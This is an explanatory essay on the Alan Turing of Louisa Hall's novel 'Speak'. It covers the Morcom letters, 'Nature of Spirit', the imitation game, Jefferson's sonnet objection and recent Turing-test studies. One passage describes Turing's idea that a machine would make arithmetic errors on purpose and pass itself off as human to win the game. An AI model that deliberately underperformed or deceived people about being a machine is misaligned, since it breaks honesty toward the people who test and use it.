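# Alan Turing as a character in Louisa Hall's novel "Speak"

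## The novel, the letters and the friendship behind them

*Speak* is the second novel by the American writer and poet Louisa Hall. Ecco, an imprint of HarperCollins, published it in the United States on 7 July 2015, and Orbit published it in Britain the same year. The book follows the making of an artificial intelligence across almost four centuries, from the diary of a seventeenth-century girl to a talking doll in the near future. Hall tells nearly all of it through documents her characters leave behind: a diary, letters, a prison memoir and transcripts of an online chat.

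Alan Turing (1912–1954), one of the letter-writers, was a real English mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science and helped to break German ciphers in the Second World War. He also proposed the Turing test, which assesses whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. In 1952 a British court convicted him of gross indecency, the offence then used to punish sex between men. He died of cyanide poisoning two years later.

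In *Speak*, Turing appears through letters to Mrs Morcom, the mother of his school friend Christopher Morcom, who died at eighteen. The friendship is documented, and the historical Turing did write to her. But Hall invented the letters in the novel, and her Turing need not share the historical Turing's opinions.

### Five voices and a doll

Before the story begins, *Speak* (Hall, 2015) lists five "voices" in reverse chronological order: Stephen R. Chinn, Gaby White, the Dettmans, Alan Turing and Mary Bradford.

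Chinn, a Silicon Valley programmer, is writing his memoirs in a Texas prison in August 2040. He was imprisoned for making the babybots, talking dolls so absorbing that the children who owned them lost interest in other people. The government banned the dolls as too lifelike and took them away. Many of the children then began to stutter and stiffen, and eventually could not move. One of them is thirteen-year-old Gaby White, whose voice comes from her chats with MARY3, the conversation program behind the dolls' speech. Chinn's defence submits the first transcript to a Texas court in November 2035 to answer the charge of "knowing creation of mechanical life". In it, MARY3 tells Gaby at once that it is a program and not a human being.

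Karl and Ruth Dettman, a married couple who escaped the Nazis, live in the 1960s. He is a computer scientist and she is a historian, and their letters record the end of their marriage. Hall modelled Karl on Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation, and was troubled when people confided in it. Mary Bradford, the earliest of the five, is a Puritan girl who keeps a diary in 1663 while she sails to Massachusetts with her parents, a husband she did not choose and a dog she loves.

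Eva, a babybot, is a sixth voice missing from the list, and she opens and closes the book. She is losing power as she lies in a heap of other babybots on a truck heading west from Houston. She explains that her speech consists of "responses selected from memory according to a formula". She calls the people whose words she has stored "the family that raised me", and wonders which of them has the right words for her situation. The documents that follow, including Turing's letters, are therefore the contents of her memory. Strong (2016) observes in *AI and the Rise of Babybots* that Turing is the only main character Hall based on a real person, and that his presence connects the invented history of the dolls to the real history of computing.

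### How the voices become one machine

Ruth Dettman, a historian, edits Mary Bradford's diary three centuries after Mary wrote it. Karl writes a conversation program named MARY after the diarist, and Ruth feeds Mary's words into it. She then wants Karl to give the program a far larger memory. Her sister, who died in the Holocaust, also left a diary, and Ruth hopes that reading it to the machine would give her sister "another chance at being alive", as Hall put it in Michigan Public's *If Robots 'Speak,' Will We Listen?* (2015).

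Karl refuses to add the memory, according to Hunter's review *Speak by Louisa Hall* in the magazine *Shoreline of Infinity*, but the program gets it anyway. Strong describes a second version, MARY2, that can recite entire personal histories, and a reviewer on Goodreads' *Speak* page says Ruth arranged the extension herself.

Chinn makes the next change in 2019, when he programs the machine for personality and calls the result MARY3. In a passage that a reader copied out on Goodreads, the program tells Gaby that it now picks its replies with Chinn's algorithm instead of statistical analysis, but that the replies still come from other people: "Nothing I say is original." Chinn also added an algorithm that introduces small, non-catastrophic errors into the program every three years. Each copy develops different errors, so the copies become less alike over time.

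A babybot is the program MARY3 in a body with sensory receptors, plus whatever its child has said to it. In Hall's future Texas, the dolls were illegal because their minds came within "a 10% deviation from human thought" and could process sensation. MARY3 itself has no body, so it remains a lawful "Non-Living Artificial Thinking Device", even though it was indistinguishable from a human 91 per cent of the time under the conditions of a Turing test.

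Turing's ideas appear throughout this chain from the Dettmans onwards. Hunter writes that Turing's work inspires Karl. Chinn remembers spending the weekends of his boyhood programming in a friend's basement, which he describes as giving them up "at the altar of Alan Turing's Intelligent Machine". MARY3 introduces itself to a sick child by quoting its score on Turing's test.

Mary's diary enters the machine through Ruth, but the reviewers don't describe how Turing's letters got there. When MARY3 lists the people it draws on most, it names Ruth Dettman and Stephen Chinn, who talked to it. The letters' presence in the machine follows from Eva's frame, and a reader on LibraryThing's *Speak* page accordingly counts correspondence among the papers that someone has read into her memory. Near the end, Eva also lists the people who made her, beginning with "A man I once knew believed I was alive."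 This is presumably Turing, who in the novel's chronology died before anyone began writing MARY. She then mentions a man who taught her to speak, his wife, who filled her with stories, a third man who gave her a body, and a child who loved her. These are the Dettmans, Chinn and Gaby.

### A pattern and its breaking

Hall used an algorithm to order the novel's voices. She told The Rumpus, an online literary magazine, that she had been wondering how a computer might write a novel differently from a human being, so she based the algorithm on two patterns, the Fibonacci sequence and the sestina. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. A sestina is a poem of six six-line stanzas and a short closing one, in which the same six words end the lines of every six-line stanza, in an order that changes by a fixed scheme. In both patterns, each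 new step depends on what came before, and Hall said this drew her to the Fibonacci sequence, which "never makes clean breaks." She did not explain how she combined the two.

Hall wrote a different voice each day, without planning how the stories would connect. Once she had them in their proper order, she decided that the book would come alive only if she used her "human power to break the pattern". She moved some of the chapters, added the babybot's voice, and gave Karl's wife, Ruth Dettman, letters of her own so that she could answer him.

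The Fibonacci sequence, which turns up in pinecones, shells and waves, also made Hall wonder how much of human development is predetermined, though she did not want to believe that it was. The first of the novel's two epigraphs, from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, imagines a day when science has tabulated every human action like a logarithm. In the plot, Chinn builds a dating service on the sequence, and according to a Goodreads reader, Turing and his classmate Chris investigate it at school.

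The book has five parts, and each returns to the same set of voices, so Turing's letters come in instalments and the reader meets Hall's Turing at different ages. In *Speak by Louisa Hall*, a review for the website BookBrowse, Foster describes him as swinging over the decades between "intellectual vigor and resignation".

### Letters without answers

Hall broke the pattern to give Ruth Dettman replies, but she did not do the same for Mrs Morcom, who never speaks in the novel. The reader learns about Mrs Morcom only from Turing's letters to her. She may still answer him within the story, since the book could simply leave out her replies.

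The silence of Chris's mother lets Hall show a person guessing what another person thinks. In one letter, Hall's Turing proposes that a machine might one day hold Chris's way of thinking, then has to imagine the bereaved mother's reaction: "I'm not sure if you're put off by the idea". Neither he nor the reader learns the answer. In another letter, partly reproduced on Goodreads' *Speak Quotes* page, he reminds her that she took him along to Gibraltar after Chris's death because she assumed he was hurt, although nobody had tested how deeply he felt. The reader learns of her kindness only through his memory of it. The one-sided correspondence also spares Hall from inventing opinions for a second historical person, who left a far smaller public record than Turing.

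Hall's Turing and the program MARY3 both address someone who may not be listening. Whenever Gaby stops typing, MARY3 asks whether she is still there, and the first transcript ends with an unanswered "Hello?"

Reviewers disagree about when the letters begin. Hunter gives two ranges for the correspondence, first "between the 1920s to the 1950s" and later the 1930s to the 1950s. Strong says the letters start when Turing is a pupil at Sherborne School, which fits either decade because the historical Turing was still there in 1930. The Goodreads report that Turing and Chris work on the Fibonacci sequence suggests the 1920s, since Christopher Morcom died in February 1930, though Turing could be recalling that work after Chris's death. The letters therefore probably begin in the 1920s. If so, Hall's Turing first writes to Mrs Morcom before her son's death rather than in response to it.

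The later letters are easier to date, at least roughly, because some of them refer to things outside the novel.

| Letter or group of letters | What it concerns | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| Sherborne letters | School, and the friendship with Chris | Strong begins the series here; late 1920s or 1930 |
| *Snow White* letter | The evil queen's speech to her mirror, which Turing calls "misguided" because she demands a voice but wants a face (The Rumpus) | Not before the film, which dates from 1937 |
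| Mind-set letter | Preserving a person's "mind-set", or pattern of thinking, in a machine after death | Later than his belief in migrating spirits, which he has given up; a reader on Goodreads puts his plans for such a machine in the 1940s |
| Jefferson letter | Professor Jefferson's claim that a machine must write a sonnet from real feeling before it can count as a mind; the memory of Gibraltar (Goodreads) | Not before June 1949, when the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the claim in a lecture |
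| Last letters | Turing's final years | Strong follows the series to his death in June 1954 |

The *Snow White* letter and the mind-set letter could appear in either order. The queen's command to her mirror is also the novel's second epigraph, and the command's last word, "speak", is the novel's title.

### Sherborne and the Clock House

Hall's starting point was a friendship that lasted about two years. Christopher Morcom, born in July 1911, was a year ahead of Turing at Sherborne, a boarding school in Dorset. They got to know each other in 1928, when Turing entered the sixth form to specialise in mathematics and science and was in the same science classes as Morcom. Turing was awkward, and other boys bullied him badly, while Morcom was polished, popular and at least as good at science. The Marginalian's *The Binary Code of Body and Spirit* (2017) describes Turing's feeling for Morcom as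 love, which Morcom returned only with warm friendship. Spartacus Educational's *Alan Turing* quotes Turing as writing that he had never thought of making friends besides Morcom, who "made everyone else seem so ordinary".

Turing and Morcom spent most of their time together talking about physics, astronomy and mathematics. Late in 1929 they were discussing these subjects and playing noughts and crosses during French lessons. That December they travelled to Cambridge to sit the entrance examinations. Morcom won a scholarship to Trinity College, but Turing won nothing.

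Morcom died of bovine tuberculosis, caught from infected milk, on 13 February 1930, before he could take up his place. The school founded a science prize in his name the same year and still awards it. Turing tried for Cambridge again, won a scholarship to King's College, and began his degree in October 1931. Spartacus Educational reports the view that Turing had come to see it as his duty to win the place Morcom had lost and then make the discoveries Morcom would have made.

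By then he was in touch with Christopher Morcom's family, who lived at the Clock House, a country home near Bromsgrove in Worcestershire. Mrs Morcom had taken a liking to Turing, her son's shy friend, and the two wrote to each other about Christopher's death. Turing stayed at the Clock House in 1932, at Easter 1933, and again that July, for what would have been Christopher's twenty-second birthday.

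On one of these visits he wrote her a short essay, "Nature of Spirit", about how a spirit is joined to a body and survives it. The manuscript gives the address of the house but no date. The Marginalian places it in July 1933. Sherborne School's archivists, who print the text in the Old Shirburnian Society's *Alan Turing and the 'Nature of Spirit'*, suggest about April 1932, which is more credible and would make Turing nineteen when he wrote it.

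## Grief and the hope that a mind could live on in a machine

### What the historical Turing told Mrs Morcom

After Christopher Morcom died, the historical Turing wrote to his own mother that he felt sure that he would "meet Morcom again somewhere" and that they would have work to do together. The Old Shirburnian Society prints these words beside "Nature of Spirit", the essay he wrote for Mrs Morcom about what might happen to a spirit after death.

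Two more sources support the school archivists' date of April 1932. The catalogue entry for *AMT/C/29*, the copy in Turing's archive at King's College, Cambridge, gives the same month as an inferred date. Andrew Hodges, who wrote the biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, gives the same year in *Another boy*, a page of his website. The two sources may not be independent, since Hodges supplied the photocopy that King's holds.

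Turing began with determinism, the idea that the present state of the universe fixes everything that will happen, including every human action. He thought astronomers had made it convincing by predicting eclipses so well. On this view, scientists who knew everything about the universe at one moment could calculate its future. But modern physicists had found that they could not know the exact state of atoms and electrons, because their instruments are made of atoms and electrons too. Turing concluded that our actions are not predestined.

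This left room for the will, which Turing supposed controls the atoms in a small part of the brain, or perhaps all over it, while the rest of the body amplifies the effect. He thought atoms elsewhere probably respond to spirit too, but seem to move by chance because nothing amplifies their movements. Hodges traces the idea that quantum physics plays a part in the brain to *The Nature of the Physical World*, a popular book by the astronomer Arthur Eddington. The journal article *True Turing* compares the essay with similar passages by Eddington and the physicist James Jeans.

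Turing took the claim that matter means nothing without spirit from the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. He had once believed that a spirit might leave for a separate universe at death, but he now thought spirit and matter were too closely connected for that. He believed that a living body "attracts" and holds a spirit. Death destroys the mechanism that holds it, and the spirit finds a new body "sooner or later perhaps immediately". He could not guess what happens during sleep. He thought spirits could probably live and communicate without bodies, but would have "nothing whatsoever to do".

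Turing states only as his opinion that the spirit survives death, and his quantum argument does not lead to that conclusion. His point about instruments does not refute determinism, because our inability to measure an atom's exact state does not prove that it lacks one. Many physicists hold the stronger view that no exact state exists. That would mean some events in the brain happen by chance, but a chance event is no more an act of will than a predetermined one. Even a will that moves atoms might die with the body.

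A year later, on 20 April 1933, after spending Easter at the Clock House, Turing offered Mrs Morcom comfort in a letter, which The Marginalian reprints. He told her that "Chris is in some way alive now". He thought people were too inclined to imagine Chris alive only at some future meeting, as he himself had done in 1930, and that it was more helpful to think of him as "just separated from us for the present". He did not mention the theory in his essay, which implied that if Chris's spirit had found another human body at once, Chris was by then a small child in another family.

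### From a spirit to a mind-set

In Orbit Books' *Meet the author of SPEAK*, Hall says she read five or six biographies of Turing, and that the long extracts from his letters in Hodges's book helped her with his grammar and diction. She came to think that he could not fully believe in the soul without a mathematical way to show that it might exist. Her reading is fair, because although "Nature of Spirit" contains no mathematics, Turing does look to physics in it for a way to believe in the soul.

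In the mind-set letter, which a reader copied out on Goodreads, Hall's Turing recalls that he used to imagine "a spirit migrating from one body to another", which is the theory in the real essay. He now imagines a spirit, "or better yet, a particular mind-set", passing into a machine after death. With such a machine, he writes, "we could capture anyone's pattern of thinking", and Mrs Morcom might know Chris again. He concedes that this may sound strange to her, then asks, "what else are our bodies, if not very able machines?"

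Replacing "spirit" with "mind-set" changes what survival requires. In the historical essay, a spirit finds its next body unaided, and the bereaved need not know where it went. A mind-set survives only if somebody records it and builds a machine to hold it, so the hope of seeing Chris again depends on an engineering project. Mrs Morcom would then have a Chris she could recognise and talk to, which the historical Turing could not promise her. But it would mean giving up the free will that he had tried to rescue. He wanted gaps in physical law where the will could act, whereas a machine can reproduce a pattern of thinking only if the thinking follows rules.

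### Could Chris come back?

Hall's Turing makes his case in a few sentences, but they contain a complete argument:

1. Human bodies, including brains, are machines.
2. A person is a pattern of thinking.
3. Someone could capture that pattern and hold it in another machine.
4. Chris could therefore come back.

The historical Turing made the claim about bodies much more precise. In 1936 he described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given that machine's instructions in a standard form. If the brain works like a computing machine, then a universal machine with the right instructions could do what the brain does. In a 1951 radio talk, he added the condition that the brain's behaviour must be predictable, in principle, by calculation. He acknowledged that Eddington had denied this on the basis of quantum physics, which had given Turing hope for Chris's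 spirit at nineteen and was now a possible obstacle to a thinking machine.

Mrs Morcom might well have disputed the claim that a person is a pattern of thinking. Turing had known Chris for about two years, mostly through science and mathematics, so Chris's way of thinking was much of what he missed. She had known her son all his life, and a machine that reasoned like him but did not remember her would be a stranger to her. The same difficulty arises in the first transcript in Hall's novel, where Gaby does not accept MARY3 as a replacement for her doll, which ran on the same program but had different memories.

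Hall's Turing could answer that a mind-set includes memories, but the machine might still have them only secondhand. Eva, the babybot who narrates the prologue, says that she has lived across centuries "in memory, though not in experience." She can describe an ocean crossing she never made, and a machine might describe Chris's childhood in the same way.

The argument is weakest on capturing the pattern, at least for Chris. Hall's Turing hopes to find a method "one day soon". If the method worked by examining a living brain, it could save people who died after its discovery, but Chris had already been dead for years. An engineer would have to work from what he left behind. In the historical Morcom's case, that included a sheet of paper on which he and Turing had played noughts and crosses, with what may be a geometry problem at its edge. His friends and family also had their memories of him.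 Turing wrote some of his down in an essay, now known from a transcript described in Science Museum Group's *'Impressions of Chris' essay*. But an essay like that records how Chris struck a friend. Many different minds could have left the same papers and impressions, so the engineer could not work out from them which mind to build.

Suppose the capture had been perfect. The engineer could then load the pattern into two machines, one for Mrs Morcom and one for Turing, and each would have an equal claim to be Chris. But they would soon differ, as MARY3 and the babybots do, because one would remember talking to his mother and the other to his friend. They could not then both be Chris, and the pattern gives no reason to choose one over the other. If neither is Chris when there are two, it is hard to see why one machine alone would be Chris, since making a second does not change the first.

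The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known answer to puzzles of this kind. He argued that strict identity is not what matters in survival, and that enough continuity of memory and character can be as good. Mrs Morcom might have settled for that, but it is less than the promise in the letter that she would know Chris again. The theory in "Nature of Spirit" avoids the puzzle, because a spirit that moves from one body to the next leaves no copy behind.

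### Ruth Dettman's sister

Ruth Dettman, who wants the program MARY to give her murdered sister another life, has even less material to work from than Hall's Turing. She lost her entire family in the Holocaust, according to Egelman's review for Bookreporter (2015), so no relatives survive to fill the gaps in her sister's diary. Other characters also believe that diaries can preserve their writers' minds. One calls them "time capsules" in a passage on Goodreads, and Mary Bradford hopes that hers will be her "mind's record, to last through generations".

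A diary contains only what its writer chose to put down, and this one stops with a death. Ruth could learn from it what her sister thought on a particular day, but not what her sister would say to her in the 1960s, which is what she would most want from a conversation.

If Hall's Turing is right that a person is a pattern of thinking, then how Ruth's sister chose her words made her who she was, more than the words themselves did. MARY3 could offer Ruth only her sister's sentences, selected by Chinn's algorithm and mixed with the sentences of everyone else in the program's memory.

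When Gaby tells MARY3 that it is "a collection of voices" and not really a person, it agrees, then asks whether that isn't always the case. In another exchange, quoted in Michigan Public's *'Speak' Asks Hard Questions About Communication And Technology* (2015), MARY3 argues that people who want to be liked also select a voice after years of listening to others, and that it merely has "more voices to select from".

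There is some truth in this, since everyone learns to speak from other people. But it doesn't help Ruth. If any mixture of voices can be a person, the machine may be one, but she has no more reason to think that person is her sister. Hall seems to feel the loss too. She told The Rumpus that she wants her characters to be "uniquely their own" and hates the idea of them as mere parts of a larger whole. She explored that discomfort by writing about individuals "absorbed in the collective mind of a machine."

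### Hasn't a book already done this?

Violet Wells, a reviewer on Goodreads, thinks the novel exaggerates the significance of its machine. She argues that anyone who reads a great writer already knows that a mind can have influence outside its body. In her view, books have long preserved consciousness, and Hall's artificial intelligence is only a more sophisticated book, or "an elaborate recording device".

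Mrs Morcom could reread her son's letters for the rest of her life without learning what he would have thought of the war or of Turing's later work, because a written text cannot answer a question its author never considered. Hall's Turing hopes for a machine that holds her son's pattern of thinking and could tell her.

It is less clear that the machines in the novel achieve this. Eva says there is "little evidence of real comprehension" in what she and the other dolls say. Unlike a book, she can choose an old sentence to suit a new situation, but she is still quoting. Wells's objection is therefore stronger against MARY3 than against the machine Hall's Turing imagines.

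Researchers now draw similar distinctions for chatbots modelled on the dead. In a paper for the 2025 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker used the term "generative ghosts" for systems that produce new material in a dead person's manner instead of repeating what the person left behind. They distinguished ghosts that present themselves as the dead person returned from those that only represent the person, and considered what it would mean for one person to have several ghosts.

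### Did grief lead the historical Turing to machine intelligence?

Hall's Turing goes directly from mourning Chris to planning a machine that could hold him. The historical Turing's path was longer, and its starting point is less certain. Hodges writes in his short biography that for at least three years after Chris's death, Turing kept returning to the question of how matter could embody a mind, Chris's in particular, and whether death could release it. He pursued the question through Eddington and then, in 1932, through John von Neumann's new book on the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Hodges believes von Neumann helped him move from emotional to rigorous enquiry. By 1933 Turing was reading Bertrand Russell on logic.

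In 1935 Turing attended lectures by the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman and learned that no one knew whether there was a definite method for deciding if any given mathematical statement can be proved. Turing showed that there is no such method. To do so he first had to define "method", which he took to mean whatever an imaginary machine could do by reading and writing symbols on a paper tape. He supported the definition partly by comparing the machine's steps with the changing "states of mind" of a person doing a calculation.

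Hodges suspects that this machine satisfied the fascination with the mind that Morcom had sparked, but he introduces the idea with "One can only speculate". His caution is justified. The letters and the essay show that grief had Turing thinking about mind and matter in 1932 and 1933, and his 1936 paper deals with minds and machines, but Hodges points to no document that connects the two. Newman's lectures are also enough to explain why Turing took up the problem.

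Turing had also encountered the idea of the body as a machine before he met Morcom. As a boy he read Edwin Tenney Brewster's *Natural Wonders Every Child Should Know*, which describes the body that way, and he later spoke of the book's influence on him. After Morcom's death, he did not move steadily towards the idea of machine intelligence. In 1938 he was still exploring whether human intuition takes steps that no machine can compute. By the end of the war he had seen what electronic equipment could do and had rejected that idea. In 1944 he told Donald Bayley, his assistant on a speech encryption project, that he wanted to build a brain.

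Goncalves (2020) argues in a doctoral thesis that Turing believed human beings have a mechanical "mindbrain" and intended to build a digital replica of it. Hall's Turing has a similar plan, but he wants to replicate the mind of one boy rather than the human mind in general.

In the 2014 film *The Imitation Game*, Turing names his codebreaking machine Christopher, after Morcom, and in the 1950s he keeps a computer of the same name at home. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects in *The Turing movie* that the real Turing never built a computer at home and never gave one that name, although Morcom's death did devastate him. The film's Turing also mourns for longer than in Hodges's account. According to Simply Charly's summary of Hodges, Turing freed himself from his emotional dependence on Morcom by finishing his 1936 paper, but in the film he is still afraid of losing Christopher almost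 twenty years later.

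## The imitation game and the feelings of others

The film takes its title from a guessing game that the historical Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), his best-known paper on thinking machines. He began with the question "Can machines think?" He saw no point in settling it by how people ordinarily use the words, because that would amount to an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question that an experiment could answer.

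### How the game works

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks questions to work out which is the woman. The man and woman type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might claim it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, and Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can make the same claim.

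A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he has the machine play against a man instead of a woman. In modern versions, the interrogator usually tries to identify the human rather than the woman.

Turing liked the game because it ignores the machine's body. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh to make it more human. But the machine does have to hide its strengths. In one of his sample exchanges, the player spends about thirty seconds adding 34,957 to 70,764 and gets an answer 100 off. Turing explained later that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it. He also accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it played badly, so failing the game would not prove that it couldn't think.

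Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This figure was a forecast for around 2000, though people often mistake it for the pass mark, and a machine that met it could still do worse than the man it replaced. In his 1951 radio talk, quoted in the Turing Archive's *Turing Quotes*, he made the bolder prediction that by the end of the century it would probably be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering.

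### A sonnet from real feeling

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester, had already set a harder condition for machines. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture that the *British Medical Journal* printed in 1949, he said that a machine could equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. He did not believe any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "grief when its valves fuse". He thought it could at most signal such feelings, and he considered that easy to arrange.

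Turing replied that if nobody can know that a machine thinks without being the machine, then nobody can know that another person thinks without being that person. This is the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that another being thinks or feels. Turing wrote that instead of arguing about it, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks."

Turing then imagined an oral examination of the sonnet-writing machine, like those teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands a subject or has learned it by rote. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering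 like this.

Jefferson could doubt that a machine feels without doubting that other people do, although Turing suggested otherwise. Other people have brains like ours and behave as we do when something hurts them, so conversation is only part of the evidence that they feel. Turing conceded that consciousness is mysterious, and said only that nobody needs to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could do well in the game. His reply is a good defence of a test for thinking, but it gives little reason to believe that a machine that passed would grieve.

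### Whose loss hurts more?

Hall's Turing raises Jefferson's claim with Mrs Morcom and applies it to mourning. He asks how anyone who suffers a loss can tell that it hurts another person as much. His example is that she took him on the trip to Gibraltar without any proof of his grief.

The historical Turing uses the polite convention in his paper to avoid an endless argument, but in the letter it becomes a kindness that Mrs Morcom might easily have withheld. Having lost her son, she could have thought that a boy who had known him for two years felt no comparable grief. Hall's Turing therefore has a personal reason to resist Jefferson. If people had to prove their feelings before anyone believed them, he could not have earned his place on the trip.

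Gaby is less generous than Mrs Morcom. In the first transcript, she tells MARY3 that adults "can't possibly know how it felt" to lose a babybot, even though some of them may have lost children. She thinks only her best friend, who also lost her doll, understands her, and "it's not because we talk." Mrs Morcom could likewise have believed in Turing's grief because they had lost the same person. A machine that had never lost anyone could not offer this kind of evidence, however well it talked.

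### Poetry and music for machines

Hall's Turing also imagines a near future in which people read poetry and play music to their machines, which appreciate both "with the same subtlety as a live human brain". When that happens, he writes, "we shall be obliged to regard the machines as showing real intelligence."

Hall appears to have adapted the second sentence from the historical Turing's 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. In it, he imagined a machine that had altered its own instructions and gone beyond what its programmers put in, like a pupil who adds to what his master taught him. He felt that one would then be "obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence". Hall keeps this conclusion but makes it depend on a response to beauty rather than learning. This moves her Turing closer to Jefferson, who also wanted a machine to feel something about a sonnet.

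The historical Turing was more playful about machines and the arts. He told *The Times* in 1949 that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. In the 1950 paper he said it might be possible to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. He did think the lack of such pleasures mattered in one way, because it would make friendship between people and machines harder. Hall's Turing, who hopes to have his friend back as a machine, needs the two to enjoy the same things.

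### From thinking to feeling

In 2015 an NPR interviewer asked Hall whether thinking dolls would also have feelings. She said she took "Alan Turing's line", explained how she understood it, and then gave a rule of her own. The historical Turing's position, her reading of it and her rule differ more than she implied.

| Position | What it applies to | What we should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 paper | People, and any machine that converses as well as they do | That they think |
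| Hall's reading of Turing | "Everyone and everything" | That they have the same feelings as we do |
| Hall's own rule | Anything that looks like life or might be life | That it is alive |

Turing's convention concerns thinking, and it extends to a machine only if the machine answers questions well. He did not propose that everything has feelings, let alone the same feelings as ours. Hall also gives him a moral motive that is missing from the paper. She says he wanted us to assume that others have feelings because deciding that they don't would be "a terrible mistake", whereas he defended the convention on the practical ground that people find it hard to exchange ideas without it.

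Hall's own rule is easier to defend than her reading of Turing, because it requires only caution, not a belief that machines feel. Someone could think that the babybots probably feel nothing and still object to leaving them piled in a truck until their power runs out. Hall supports the rule with history, arguing that whenever people have said a being was not fully alive, they have been "terribly, terribly wrong". This holds only for the cases she has in mind, since people are right to say that clocks and puppets are not alive.

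Hall's rule is also vague about what "might be life", and following it can do harm. The children in the novel followed it with their babybots and lost interest in other people, so the rule would have protected the dolls without helping the children.

### "I know how you feel"

Late in the first transcript, Gaby says she feels like a little balloon on a very thin string, about to vanish. MARY3 replies, "I know how you feel."

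Joseph Weizenbaum, the model for Karl Dettman, would have objected to that sentence. Hall told NPR that he believed a machine cannot understand people, empathise with them or feel pain, so a machine that claims to is dishonest. He also thought that people who stayed up all night telling ELIZA their secrets should be forming honest relationships with one another instead.

Hall's Turing could answer that Weizenbaum has assumed what he needs to prove. Mrs Morcom could not check that she knew how her son's friend felt, but nobody would have called her dishonest for saying she did. If a machine could discuss Gaby's loss as well as Turing's imaginary machine discusses its sonnet, Gaby would also have some reason to believe it when it said it knew how she felt.

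This reply does not support the case for ELIZA. Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, knew that it worked by spotting keywords and turning people's statements back on them, and a few minutes of the oral examination would have exposed this. Turing could therefore have agreed with Weizenbaum about ELIZA while disagreeing about what later machines might do.

MARY3 tells Gaby, "I can only respond. When you aren't talking to me, I'm only waiting." The comparison with Gaby is apt, because she can no longer speak or leave her room. But MARY3 takes its replies from other people, so Gaby cannot tell whether it understands the comparison or has borrowed a lonely person's words.

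Weizenbaum's worry about honesty also applies to the imitation game, which a machine wins by pretending to be human. MARY3, by contrast, tells Gaby at the start that it is a program. Weizenbaum's worry about relationships would remain even if the machine were sincere, since a doll that really understood a child could still leave her with no other friends.

### What would 91 per cent show?

When MARY3 quotes its Turing test score, Gaby isn't sure she believes it, because she wonders whether MARY3 is "actually a person, pretending to be a machine".

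Gaby's doubt is reasonable, and the score makes it more so. If people usually can't tell MARY3 from a human by what it types, Gaby can't either. MARY3's assurance that it is a program is no better evidence than the woman's assurance, in Turing's game, that she is the woman.

MARY3 does not explain in the transcript how the test worked. In a game with one human and one machine, the 91 per cent figure is unlikely to mean that interrogators chose wrongly that often. They would be wrong only half the time if the two were exactly alike, so a 91 per cent error rate would mean that MARY3 seemed more human than the humans did. The figure could instead mean that interrogators recognised the machine in 9 per cent of games and had to guess in the other 91 per cent. Half of those guesses would be correct, so interrogators would be right in 54.5 per cent of all games. By the same arithmetic, Turing's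 forecast of 70 per cent corresponds to a machine that interrogators recognise in 40 per cent of games, so MARY3 would be far better than that machine.

Real models have also done better than Turing forecast. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites five-minute games, reported by Jones and Bergen in 2025, in which interrogators took GPT-4.5, playing a persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), interrogators in a follow-up had fifteen minutes and were right in only 41 per cent of games against GPT-5. In a Finnish test described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

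A score like MARY3's depends on the judges as well as the machine. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of short written answers, one by a person and one by GPT-5. People told them apart somewhat better than chance, but GPT-5 did so much more accurately, so the answers contained clues that the human judges missed. When the task was to pick out the AI's answer, frequent chatbot users did better. Gaby, who has talked to a babybot for most of her life, might be harder to fool than the people who tested MARY3.

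Even a perfect score would not show that MARY3 feels anything. In Turing's view, it would be a good reason to treat MARY3 as thinking, but Gaby won't accept conversation as proof of thought even in her own case. When she says her mind is going numb, MARY3 points out that she must still be thinking, because she is talking to it. She replies, "Who says talking to you means I'm thinking?"

The score also would not show that a machine could pass as Chris. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this harder kind of imitation with a system that drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. The judges, who were friends and colleagues, picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish the result from chance. The game also gave the players a set topic, to stop judges from asking about, for example, last year's birthday present. Mrs Morcom would surely have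 asked her son that sort of question, and he left no comparable archive of messages to help a machine answer it.

### A voice without a face

The film explains why Hall's Turing, in the *Snow White* letter, thinks the queen is misguided to demand a voice when she wants a face. She commands the slave in her magic mirror to speak, then adds, "Let me see thy face." Hall ends her epigraph before those words, on the command that gives the novel its title. Her characters also have to make do with words. A machine might give Mrs Morcom back her son's way of talking, but if she wanted to see him again, she would be making the queen's mistake.

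The players in the imitation game are hidden from the interrogator too, and Turing removed the sound of their voices. He thought typed words were enough to judge a mind by. Hall partly agrees. When The Rumpus asked whether her characters are misguided in searching for something more, she said she was "in league with" them and would not be a writer if she didn't believe in the magic of voice.

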